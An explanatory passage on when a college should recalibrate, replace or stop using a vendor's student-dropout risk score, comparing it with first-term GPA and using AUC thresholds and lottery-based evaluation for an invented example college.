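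### When to recalibrate, use the simple rule or stop

If the model ranks students usefully but its predicted risks are wrong by a similar factor across the bands, as they are here, the college should recalibrate it. If the errors differ between kinds of student, the vendor needs to refit the model. Once advisers start acting on the scores, the college should base any correction on the students who remain after excluding anyone contacted because of a score. Those who lost the lottery are among the students to include.

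A college should use first-term GPA, which is free and which advisers already understand, unless two or three cohorts show that the vendor's score is clearly better by enough to justify its price. On the first year's figures, the invented college has little reason to pay $30,000 for the January list alone. If the score comes at no extra cost with advising software the college needs anyway, it may as well keep the score and show GPA beside it.

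The college should stop using the score if it can't show that the model ranks students better than chance. With 240 students who left and 360 who stayed, an AUC of 0.55 has a confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.60, so an AUC of 0.55 or lower would be reason enough to stop. The college should also stop if the vendor won't supply past scores, because then it can't check them. If pooled results show that the model fails only for older students, the college can use GPA for that group and keep the score for the rest.

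If several years of lottery results rule out a worthwhile benefit from the advisers' calls, replacing the model is unlikely to help. The college should change what advisers offer the students they call, or spend the money on something else, such as small grants for unpaid bills.
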